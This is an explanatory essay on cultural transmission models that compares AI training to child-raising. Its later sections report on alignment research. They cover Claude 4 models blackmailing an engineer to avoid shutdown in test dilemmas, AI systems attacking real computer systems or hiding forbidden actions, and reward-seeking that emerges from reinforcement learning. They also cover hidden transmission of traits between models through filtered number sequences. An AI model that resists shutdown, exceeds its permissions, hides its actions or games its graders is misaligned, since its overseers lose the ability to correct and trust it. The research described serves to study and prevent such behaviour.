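Whatever the first teacher held, the chance that a learner holds A approaches the prior of 80 percent as the chain grows, because the prior affects every learner and the first teacher's value enters only once. Learners switch from B to A with probability 0.374 and from A to B with probability 0.094, so when 80 percent of many such chains are at A, about 7.5 percent of all chains switch in each direction and the share at A stays the same. Griffiths and Kalish prove that chains approach the prior with any number of hypotheses, as long as a chain can get from each one to every other.

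When learners see more of the teacher's behavior, the chain ends up in the same place but can take much longer to get there. If each learner sees three acts instead of one, the first learner's chance of adopting A falls from 37 to 11 percent, and the chance doesn't pass 40 percent until the fifth learner. With ten acts, passing 40 percent takes about 290 learners, or some 7,000 years of human generations. A shared leaning may therefore determine the final outcome but explain little of what happens in any period historians can study.

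A written text can change the long-run outcome because it brings the founder's value into the chain at every step, just as the prior enters at every step. Suppose each learner sees one act by the previous learner and also reads one passage by the founder, who held B, and that the passage suggests B to 90 percent of readers. If learners give the act and the passage equal weight, the long-run chance of A is 43 percent instead of 80 percent.

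The prior need not be inborn. Griffiths and Kalish include anything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, such as memory limits or knowledge from other areas of life. A child who already believes that God watches everyone may adopt honesty as a rule after seeing only a few examples of it. Parents or schools could therefore change the prior, although the proof assumes that it stays the same from one learner to the next.

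### When learners pick the likeliest value

The outcome is different if learners always adopt the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling. In the example with one act, an act typical of B outweighs the prior, since 0.9 × 0.2 is more than 0.1 × 0.8. Every learner therefore adopts the value the act is typical of, which differs from the teacher's 10 percent of the time, whichever value the teacher holds. In the long run, the chain is at A only half the time, and the prior has no effect.

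The prior matters again if some acts fit A and B equally well. For example, a person who is honest on principle and one who fears getting caught behave alike most of the time. Learners who see such an act have only the prior to go on, so they adopt A. If half of all acts are like this, the long-run chance of A is 92 percent. It would be the same for any prior between 50 and 90 percent, so even a slight leaning toward A can make it the dominant value.

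People may do something in between. Griffiths and Kalish point out that people often choose options in proportion to their probability, as sampling would predict. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish and colleagues (2007) had chains of people learn how one quantity depends on another, with each person learning from the previous person's answers. The chains converged on relationships that reflected the participants' own leanings, as the theory predicts. But people have much less reason to resist a drifting answer in such a task than in religion or politics.

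The simple chain also gives each learner a single teacher. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, found that learners' leanings no longer directly determine the outcome when each learner has several teachers. For example, each learner might see one act by each of five random adults, interpret the five acts as if they all came from one person, and then sample a value from the posterior. In a large population where everyone starts with B, the share of A rises to only about 10 percent and stays there, even though every learner's prior favors A by four to one. If A's share passes about 21 percent, it climbs to 99 percent. Treating several people's behavior as evidence of one shared value works much like a conformist bias, which can protect an established value from learners' leanings.

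### Stability without accurate copying

Other researchers have used learners' leanings to explain why traditions last. The anthropologist Dan Sperber outlined their theory, cultural attraction, in 1996. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a trait can be stable in a population even if people change it every time they pass it on, as long as the changes tend toward the same version. That version, such as the standard form of a folktale, is called a cultural attractor.

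*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) distinguishes between preserving what one observes and reconstructing it. A child learning to tie her shoes tries to preserve each step. A student who sees a misspelled word on the board reconstructs the correct spelling in her notes, so she doesn't copy the mistake. Children learning the word "red" shift its meaning toward the shade that human color vision makes most salient, whatever samples they saw first. No shade of indigo stands out in this way, and the meaning of "indigo" varies more from person to person.

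Reconstruction of this kind can keep a custom more stable than careful copying would. Suppose each generation remembers how many days a year to fast with a typical error of one day. If the errors are random and people otherwise copy exactly, the rule will typically be ten days away from the original after 100 generations. If each generation also moves the number a fifth of the way toward one that everyone finds natural, the rule typically stays within about 1.7 days of that natural number for as long as the custom lasts. But if the founder asked for ten days more than the natural number, only about one of those extra days would remain after ten generations.

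Models of selective copying instead explain stability by assuming that people copy fairly accurately and that traits spread because people prefer to copy some people or some versions over others. Suppose an easily remembered version of a folktale becomes common. In a selection model, tellers hear several versions and repeat the one they remember best. In an attraction model, each teller fills the gaps in a half-remembered story, and the results resemble one another because human memories work alike. According to the encyclopedia, both could happen at once, and researchers now mostly disagree about which matters more.

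Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd argued that selection determines the outcome even when attraction is strong. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* describes their model, in which people may think of the moon as a being with intentions, as a big rock, or as something in between. The views in between are less coherent, so people who hear them move toward one of the extremes. Soon almost everyone is at an extreme, and the population behaves as if there were only two traits. If people who think of the moon as a rock are more successful or more vocal, others copy them and their view replaces the other.

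This conclusion depends on attraction rarely moving people from one extreme to the other. Suppose copying increases the share p of people who see the moon as a rock by 0.1 × p(1 − p) per generation, but 5 percent of those people revert to the more intuitive view each generation. The two forces balance when half the population holds each view. If 10 percent or more revert, the rock view disappears despite its advantage in copying. The relative strength of selection and attraction therefore has to be measured, and it probably varies from trait to trait.

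Claidière and colleagues treat selection as a special case of attraction, and Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, argue that converging transformations can produce and maintain culture without either copying or selection. Their argument doesn't establish how often real traditions work that way. Another problem is that researchers have used the term "attractor" in four different ways, according to Buskell's *What are cultural attractors?* (2017). If an attractor is just the place where versions cluster, calling it an attractor doesn't explain the cluster. The explanation has to come from something researchers can identify independently, such as color vision or memory.

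### Moral positions that are easier to defend

The arguments that people find convincing could partly explain how values change. In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin (2016) defends attraction theory by arguing that people pass on culture mainly through processes such as argument and selective trust, which may not have evolved for faithful copying. Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling's moral argument theory is more specific, and researchers can test it against opinion polls.

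Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) explain in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* that nearly everyone accepts arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly conservatives. The side of an issue with more of the widely accepted arguments has an argument advantage and should gain support over time. Supporters of gay marriage, for instance, can appeal to fairness and liberty, whereas opponents rely more on authority and purity.

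Researchers measure the advantage by asking people which kinds of argument could support each side, including the side they reject. If someone chooses two of the four widely accepted kinds for "yes" and one for "no", the advantage of "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The researchers then average these scores over all respondents. Liberals and conservatives give very similar answers, with a correlation of 0.92 across 27 issues, so the measure does not simply reflect which side people are on.

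Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, give the equations. Let L and C be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged position, P its share in the whole population, a the size of the advantage, and k the probability that a person hears another's argument in a given period and is open to it. Then

**L′ = L + k[(1 − L)P − (1 − a)L(1 − P)]**

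**C′ = C + k(P − C)**

Liberals who hear an opposing argument are less likely to switch if their current position has the advantage, which is why the factor 1 − a appears. Conservatives are equally open to both sides, so they move toward the average opinion around them.

With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, an even split in both groups, a = 0.4 and k = 0.5, the shares change as follows:

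| Period | Liberals holding the advantaged position | Conservatives holding it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 50% |
| 5 | 68% | 58% |
| 10 | 79% | 70% |

Conservatives move in the same direction as liberals but lag behind them, even though they see no argument that favors either side. They move because they hear the advantaged position more often as more liberals adopt it.

The direction of change follows from the assumption that some arguments persuade everyone and others persuade only conservatives. Earlier tests of this assumption gave mixed results. Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested it in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* by giving 375 people arguments on nine issues. According to Strimling's summary in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness can persuade both liberals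 and conservatives, while more conservative arguments mostly persuade people who are already conservative.

### How well the theory predicts change

In 2019, Strimling and three colleagues compared the theory's predictions for 74 issues with more than 40 years of American polling. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* reports that positions gained ground if arguments about fairness and harm supported them, and the stronger the connection, the faster they gained. Opinion changed quickly on gay rights, but more slowly on euthanasia and on banning pornography, where both sides have strong arguments. Positions that rested on loyalty, authority, purity or religion sometimes gained support for a while but lost it in the long run among both liberals and conservatives.

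Strimling and colleagues examined 33 issues in surveys from 94 societies and found that opinions changed in similar ways around the world, which would not be expected if they merely drifted at random. However the researchers split the societies in half, the changes in the two halves correlated at between 0.57 and 0.95. Opinions changed fastest on homosexuality. The odds that a person considered it justifiable (the share who did divided by the share who didn't) rose by a factor of about 1.9 per decade, enough to raise acceptance from 30 to 45 percent in ten years.

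Across all 33 issues, the correlation between argument advantage and change in opinion was 0.63. In the analyses the researchers specified in advance, it was 0.87 for ten issues from one set of surveys and 0.54 for fifteen issues from another. Opinion also moved faster toward the position with the argument advantage in societies where people relied more on arguments about harm and fairness.

These correlations partly result from how the researchers calculated them. They counted each issue twice, once for each side, which raises the correlation when the theory predicts the direction of change correctly, even if it gets the speeds wrong. The advantaged side is also usually the one liberals favor, so anything else that makes societies more liberal, such as growing prosperity, would produce some of the same correlation. Strimling and colleagues reply that theories about prosperity have not explained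 why some issues change faster than others. Differences in speed are therefore a better test of the theory than the direction of change.

Some predictions were also clearly wrong. Widely accepted arguments favor giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for this fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising immigration may have raised economic concerns that the theory doesn't cover. Acceptance of parents beating their children rose, even though arguments about harm and fairness count against it.

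Forecasts are a harder test, because nobody can adjust the theory to fit results that don't exist yet. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, published their predictions before the next wave of the General Social Survey came out. The predictions were right about the direction of change for 68 percent of 60 questions. Extending past trends gave the right direction for 60 percent, little better than chance.

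The theory was much less accurate about the size of the changes. Its typical error was 5.4 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for a forecast that nothing would change. The pandemic had forced the survey to switch from interviews to web questionnaires, and the response rate fell from 60 to 17 percent. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol also seem to have shifted opinions on police violence and on free speech for people who advocate a military takeover. Without the 14 questions related to these events, the theory predicted the direction of change correctly 76 percent of the time, but the researchers chose which questions to exclude after seeing the results.

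Over longer periods, a steady leaning should matter more relative to passing events. Strimling and colleagues used opinions up to 2010 to predict those of 2018. Their typical error was 4.5 points, compared with 5.3 for extending past trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. This test is less strict than a real forecast, because they measured the argument advantages years after 2010, when public debate may already have changed which arguments came to mind.

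The theory describes adults changing their minds within a generation, and it assumes that people's sense of which arguments count stays the same. If children learn to care more about fairness than loyalty, parents and schools can change that sense, which could also change the direction in which opinions shift.

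## Developers as parents of AI models, and where the comparison fails

The developers of a language model decide much of what it learns from, as parents and schools do for a child. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, build a proposal on this comparison. They object that developers usually turn to a model's values only after pretraining, when it already has most of its skills, and they compare this to putting lipstick on a pig. They think this delay explains why users can so easily jailbreak a model, or get it to drop its values with a cunning prompt.

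One proposal is to rewrite the pretraining text so that a model learns skills and values together. Instead of the bare text of *Moby Dick*, the model would learn from a first-person account of someone reading it. Facts about forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about stewardship. Developers usually shuffle the text, but here it would run from easy to hard, starting with simple definitions of honesty and ending with ethical dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. Existing language models would probably have to do the rewriting because there is so much text.

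Aydin and colleagues ran no experiments. They use the parenting analogy because humans are the only generally intelligent beings that anyone has successfully taught values, but they caution against relying on it too much. They also accept that early training in values may not be enough by itself.

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, writes down the values it wants a model to have in a document it calls a constitution. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, the 2023 version took principles from sources including the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service. Developers used these principles to generate training data, so the document was more an input to training than a description of the finished model. In 2024 Anthropic added "character training", in which researchers check how each trait they train changes the model's behavior.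 This is deliberate socialization in the economists' sense, although few parents write down the values they want to pass on.

### What corresponds to what

The table pairs the parts of the human models with their nearest AI counterparts. Aydin and colleagues compare training with upbringing but do not discuss the mathematical models, so most of the pairings are inferences.

| Human models | Language models | Basis for the match | Does the human assumption hold? |
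|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | The developer | Aydin and colleagues | Partly. Developers shape a model on purpose, but often toward values unlike their own. |
| Effort | Work and computing power spent on training values | Inference | Partly. The kind of training can matter more than the amount. |
| Surrounding society | The authors of the pretraining text | Inference | Partly. The text affects behavior, but not in proportion to how often each view appears. |
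| Peers | Characters in scripted dialogues | Aydin and colleagues | Hardly. The characters are part of the developer's material. |
| Peers | Other models in use at the same time | Inference | Hardly. Meeting them leaves a model's weights unchanged unless developers train on the exchange. |
| Inborn leanings | A model's tendencies before post-training | Inference | No. They come from text, and developers can change them. |
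| Number of teachers | Very many authors in pretraining, one company in post-training | Inference | No. The human models have no teacher with so many pupils. |

In the basic human model, the parent acts first and society acts only if the parent fails. For AI models the order is reversed, since pretraining on society's text comes before the developer's post-training. The order doesn't change the formula if the two steps are independent. Suppose a model picks up the intended value from its pretraining text with probability q, and post-training then succeeds with probability τ whatever the model picked up. The chance that it ends up with the value is still τ + (1 − τ)q.

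The learner's own leanings are harder to fit into the comparison. A child has some before meeting anyone, whereas a neural network starts with random weights and gets its leanings from the pretraining text. That text therefore plays the role of both society and inborn leanings, which models of human transmission treat as separate causes. In chains of human learners, the shared leanings stay fixed and eventually determine the outcome, but developers can change the leanings of AI models from one model to the next.

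### The pretraining text as a society

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model behaves the way its training text describes AI systems behaving. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction passages. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

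The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. One answer was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers or the public would want. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the model's own values. A parent with imperfect empathy would choose the second option, which the test counts as misaligned.

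Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents for only some of the questions, to see whether any effect would carry over to the rest.

| Training text | Misaligned answers, questions with synthetic documents | Misaligned answers, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

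The text clearly affects the models' answers, but the models did not copy it at random. If they had, the drop in misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent would mean that good examples made up 80 percent of the text that influenced those answers. An equal amount of bad text should then have raised the figure to 89 percent, but it rose only to 51. Good examples were far more effective than bad ones, which looks like a content bias, although the experiment doesn't show where such a bias would come from.

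The result gives weaker support to the popular worry that stories about evil AI make real AI evil. Random guessing would produce 50 percent misaligned answers, so the model trained on ordinary text may have had no settled leaning. Bad examples also had no effect on questions outside the topics they covered. However, removing most discussion of AI reduced misaligned answers on both sets of questions.

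All four models then went through the same post-training, with more than two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still gave misaligned answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model that had seen good examples. If post-training were a parent with a fixed τ, the first model's fall from 45 to 34 percent would make τ about 0.24, and the second model would have fallen from 9 to 7 percent, but it stayed at 9. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse by people, such as requests for toxic content, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI.

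In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, a model that had seen extra bad examples ended up less misaligned after post-training than one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that post-training can more easily target a behavior that appeared often in earlier training. If they are right, sheltering a model from every bad example could make it harder to correct later.

The same experiments count against one part of the proposal to raise models like children. Aydin and colleagues want developers to instill values from the very first token (a word or piece of a word), because the chance of deep alignment may have passed by the end of pretraining. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last tenth of training before post-training. But they did not rewrite all the training text around a single first-person character, so the larger proposal remains untested.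 Their models were also small and were tested on choosing between two written answers, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

### Teaching reasons and drilling cases

In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. When the models had to act on their own with software tools, they fell back on patterns from pretraining, probably including science fiction about dangerous AI, much as a child whose parents fail to pass on their values picks up values from the rest of society. As evidence, Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

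The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of dilemmas, kept only the transcripts in which the AI did the right thing, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those transcripts. In another version, the AI also explained its ethical reasons. In a third, a user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma and asked for advice, and the AI's answers closely followed the constitution.

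| Additional training | Amount, in tokens | Misaligned behavior in three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| Good behavior with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Good behavior with ethical reasons, more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as the best drilling and used about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also produced the best overall result on a broader test of misaligned behavior, which matters more because developers cannot anticipate every situation. Anthropic drilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose training used the newer methods.

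Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than training on examples of good behavior alone. Their checks suggest that the quality of the answers mattered at least as much as the switch to giving advice. As the last step in preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19 percent, worse than after training on examples alone. The rewriting may have helped by adding better reasons, but it could also have changed the answers in other ways.

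Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably. The stories described the character's thoughts as well as its actions, and many were about ordinary situations such as a difficult conversation. None of this material targeted blackmail, but a large set of it reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training together worked better than either alone, which in the economists' terms is closer to cultural complementarity than to substitution.

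A model can know the constitution without adopting it. After this training, models gave different answers when researchers asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". A student who can recite a church's doctrine without believing it would show a similar gap. But models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better in the blackmail test, so they were probably not just memorizing it.

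Despite these successes, it remains unclear how far such training reaches. Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings. Lindsey said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take.

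Both findings can be true. Kutasov and colleagues tested for blackmail, research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, and a broader but still limited set of problems, and they acknowledge that they could have missed other failures. Human upbringing can also have narrow effects. For example, parents strongly influence which church their children belong to, but not how often those children attend in middle age. Narrow effects are more dangerous in a model because it may face situations that nobody imagined during training.

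### Rewards that select values nobody chose

In the basic model of human cultural transmission, children can acquire only values that some adult already holds. But reinforcement learning can spread a previously very rare tendency that no developer intended. If an AI model scores well by working out what the grader rewards, it will do more of that, even if the developers only wanted it to solve the problem.

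Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during this kind of training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking a high score for its own sake.

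A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a rewarded habit by 4/3. A habit that works on only one kind of task starts at 10 percent and reaches 97 percent after 20 rounds on that task. If developers instead spread the 20 rounds over 20 kinds of task, each of these narrow habits gets one round and reaches only 13 percent. But pleasing the grader works on every task, so it benefits from all 20 rounds and reaches 24 percent even if it starts at 0.1 percent. *Physics of RL*, which uses a more careful toy model, also finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very unlikely.

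Evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and that another authority, such as its users, preferred something else. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore does not automatically produce reward-seeking, but one failed replication on another model cannot show what makes the difference.

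The prediction about variety seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that more varied safety training helped. When they added descriptions of software tools and more complicated instructions to ordinary chat exercises, behavior in the blackmail and sabotage tests improved slightly faster. This was probably because those exercises rewarded good behavior. Variety spreads whatever the rewards have in common, which may be the intended value or a weakness that all the graders share. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

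A parent can make a similar mistake. A father who pays his daughter for good grades may teach her to love learning or to copy from her classmates. The economic models leave out the second outcome, because in them a parent's effort either succeeds or has no effect.

### Wanting a value one does not hold

Under imperfect empathy, parents want children to live by the parents' own preferences, but developers often want a model to live by different ones. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes its researchers as trying to create an ideal "assistant" persona, which is a role rather than a copy of the staff. The instruction that Kutasov and colleagues found most effective for generating good behavior in the training dilemmas described an AI that objects openly to unjust rules but leaves the final decision to humans. The people who wrote that instruction need not defer to anyone in this way.

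Part of the theory still applies after this change. ΔV can stand for what the developer loses if the model acquires a different value from the intended one, and q for the chance that the model would acquire the intended value from pretraining alone. The formula τ = (1 − q)ΔV then implies that developers should work hardest on values that are rare in the pretraining text. Deference may well be one of these, since most people who write about their lives do not present themselves as assistants.

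The theory's long-run predictions do not apply to AI models. Two human groups settle into a stable mixture only because children become the next generation's parents. When Anthropic replaces one Claude model with another, its staff still choose which values to train toward, whatever values the old model had. Models take part in training their successors, but people can change those target values between versions without waiting a generation.

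### Starting over

Unlike parents, who cannot raise the same child twice, developers can train several versions of a model from the same starting point, test them, and discard the ones they don't like. This let Kutasov and colleagues compare many kinds of training, whereas researchers who study human families have to rely on twins and adoptions.

Testing can make up for unreliable training. Suppose 30 percent of training runs produce a model with some harmful value, and a test rejects 90 percent of these models and none of the others. About 4 percent of the models that pass will have the value. But if developers have trained their models on cases like those in the test, the test may reject only half of the models with the value, and about 18 percent of those that pass will have it. Kutasov and colleagues warn about this risk because in their experiments such training improved test scores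 without improving behavior on a separate audit.

Developers can also look inside a model, which no parent can do with a child. They can measure the network's activity while it works and read the reasoning that many models write out before answering. Lindsey expects the written reasoning to become less informative as models get better at solving problems without it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so Anthropic's team is putting more work into methods that examine the network directly. For now, being able to inspect a model gives developers an advantage over parents, but it doesn't guarantee that developers will find a value they didn't intend.

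### One decision for millions of copies

If each of a million children, raised in separate families, independently has a 1 percent chance of acquiring some harmful value from their parents, about 10,000 will acquire it, and almost always between 9,700 and 10,300. If one developer has a 1 percent chance of giving its model that value and releases a million copies, there is a 99 percent chance that no copy has it and a 1 percent chance that they all do. The average is the same, but there is virtually no chance that all the children acquire the value.

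Effective population size is another way to describe this difference. If three developers each supplied a third of all the models in use, the effective size would be about three, however many copies were running. A chance event at one company, such as which draft of a document goes into training, could then change a large part of the population at once. In this respect, a developer is more like a state with a single school curriculum than a parent, though a state has to teach its curriculum through thousands of teachers.

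### No life outside the lessons

Children spend much of their time in places their parents do not control. They can also compare what their parents preach with what their parents do. Schools face similar limits, and German-American families could teach at home what schools had banned. A model's weights change only during training, on material that developers selected or failed to remove, so the model has no separate setting where someone else might undo what it was taught.

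Aydin and colleagues try to supply a kind of childhood by putting a first-person character into the training text. But their dialogues are scripts, and the model learns to predict both sides. The grandfather in a scripted dialogue cannot notice that his grandchild has misunderstood him and try another explanation. Aydin and colleagues leave open whether such training would create a genuine person or only a stable simulation of one, and argue that a stable character would be useful in either case.

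Developers have much more control over what a model encounters than any parent has over what a child encounters. That control also removes a safeguard. A child with mistaken parents may still learn better values from a teacher or a friend, but a model with a mistaken developer has to rely on good values already in the pretraining text.

### Customers choose too

In models of human cultural transmission, a value can spread because people who hold it have larger families. An AI model's values can spread because companies run more copies of the models that customers prefer. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that customers may like a flexible model that they can adapt to almost any purpose, and that a model with deeply rooted values might be harder to adapt. Suppose the two models start with half the market each, and every year 10 percent of the firmer model's users switch to the flexible one.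 After five years, the firmer model's share falls to about 30 percent, with no change in its training.

Developers may change their training to favor the values customers pay for. A company that kept only those values would resemble the parents in Adriani and Sonderegger's model, who teach honesty only if it raises the child's income. Aydin and colleagues argue that a product has little competitive advantage if a cunning prompt can turn it against its owner, so some customers should be willing to pay for firmer values. That depends on whether customers can recognize such values. A buyer can judge a model's skill at writing or programming in an afternoon, but may never see the rare situation in which its values matter.

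## What is passed on from one AI model to the next

Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote. If the older model praises owls repeatedly, the new one will probably favor them too. Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass to the new model even after every mention of it is deleted from the text.

### Traits hidden in numbers

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student, a fresh copy of the model the teacher came from, trains on the remaining numbers and never sees the instruction about cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes answers, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"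 Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning.

The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. The student has to change its weights to reproduce those numbers, and those weights also affect what it writes about animals. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect disappeared when training skipped the digits that the teacher and the student would have predicted differently.

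In models of human cultural transmission, a learner has to observe behavior that reflects a trait in order to acquire it. A secretly devout father who taught his daughter only arithmetic would not make her devout. But an AI model can pass on a trait through numbers it generates, mainly because teacher and student start from the same weights. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the effect does not appear when the two come from different original models.

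A trait can pass between different models if the choice of training examples carries the hidden influence. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They score each pair by how much an instruction, such as to love owls, strengthens the teacher's preference for the better answer. If the teacher is equally likely to write either answer without the instruction, but twice as likely to write the better one as the worse one with it, the score is the logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. The highest-scoring pairs appear to have nothing to do with owls, but training on them produces the instructed behavior, even in other kinds of models.

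The version with numbers is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The "rank" of the addition limits how complicated the changes can be. In one experiment, the student mentioned a wolf in 50 percent of its answers at rank 32, but in only 1 percent at rank 2 and 10 percent at rank 512. The model's ordinary rate was 9 percent. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

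The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The 50 percent figure came from using the same system prompt in training and testing, and it dropped to 13 percent when the test had no system prompt. Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect reliably only with low-rank training, but treats this as a clue to the mechanism. Cloud and colleagues found strong effects in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not published how that service trains models.

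### Ten generations of owls

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the step from teacher to student ten times. They started with three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and fine-tuned each on 90 examples of answers that named the owl. Each teacher then continued 30,000 number sequences. For each teacher, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers that contained only digits and punctuation. That copy then produced the numbers used to train the next one.

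The researchers asked every model 20 questions that called for a choice of animal, three times each. The teachers mentioned an owl in all their answers. The first students mentioned one in 55.6 percent of their answers (100 of 180), and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent (38 of 180). The original model did not mention an owl in any of its 300 answers.

Over the nine steps after the first, the rate therefore fell to 38 percent of its starting value. The ninth root of 0.38 is about 0.898, so the rate fell by an average of about 10 percent per step. If the rate had fallen by the same proportion at every step as it did at the first, only 0.3 percent of the tenth generation's answers would have mentioned an owl. The first step differs from the others because the teachers learned from text about owls and all later models learned only from numbers.

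The preference faded much more slowly than human values would if they passed only from parent to child. In that case, descendants would barely resemble their ancestors after ten generations, even in religiosity.

It is unclear whether the owl preference would disappear in a longer chain. At a steady loss of 10 percent per step, the rate would be about 7 percent in generation 20 and 2.5 percent in generation 30. But the average loss fell from 14 percent per step in the first half of the chain to 7 percent in the second. A curve that levels off at 23 percent fits the data somewhat better than a steady decline, although ten generations are too few to distinguish the two.

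### Traces of a trait that behavior does not show

Vo and colleagues also measured how each teacher's internal activity on questions about animals differed from the original model's, and how far each student had moved in the same direction. To avoid circularity, they judged each lineage by the teachers of the other two. By the tenth generation, the students still had about 57 percent of their teachers' shift, so the internal change faded more slowly than the behavior.

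All the training used Qwen's default system prompt. Changing that prompt in the test almost silenced the students, though not their teachers:

| Answers that mention an owl | Default system prompt | No system prompt | Prompt that names the model ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 100% | 80% | 97% |
| Tenth generation | 21.1% | 0% | 1.7% |

With no system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned an owl, but the internal shift was still there on all 20 questions, at about 30 percent of its usual size. The researchers then calculated how each of these students differed internally from the original model and added that difference to the original model's activity while it wrote. This made the original model mention owls in 19 percent of its answers with no system prompt. When the researchers added differences from two lineages that had not passed on the preference, the model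 never mentioned owls.

This intervention is better evidence than the internal measurement alone, because even a deliberately meaningless direction, which the researchers built from two sets of questions about dolphins, gave positive readings. The intervention also requires only the student and the original model, whereas the main measurement requires the teachers, which an outside inspector may not have. Still, the researchers knew to look for owls. They did not test whether a model that never shows the preference can pass it on.

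The rates of decline describe favorable cases. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training. All eight always named the owl, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent, because some kept writing words. The researchers had fixed one of the three seeds in advance and chose the other two because much of their data passed. A fourth lineage, whose teacher wrote mostly text, never passed on the preference. A filter may therefore keep an obvious trait from being passed on more easily than a faint one, because it leaves less data to train on.

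Each generation also restarted from the same model, which has about seven billion weights. If a developer switched to a different starting model partway through, transmission through numbers would probably stop. But restarting prevents changes from building up in the weights.

### Traits in plain sight

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) compared chains with and without a restart, this time leaving the trait in the training text. They tested seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call "bliss". In the basic version, a model with the trait gave advice on everyday problems, a fresh copy of the original model was then trained on its answers, and the cycle repeated.

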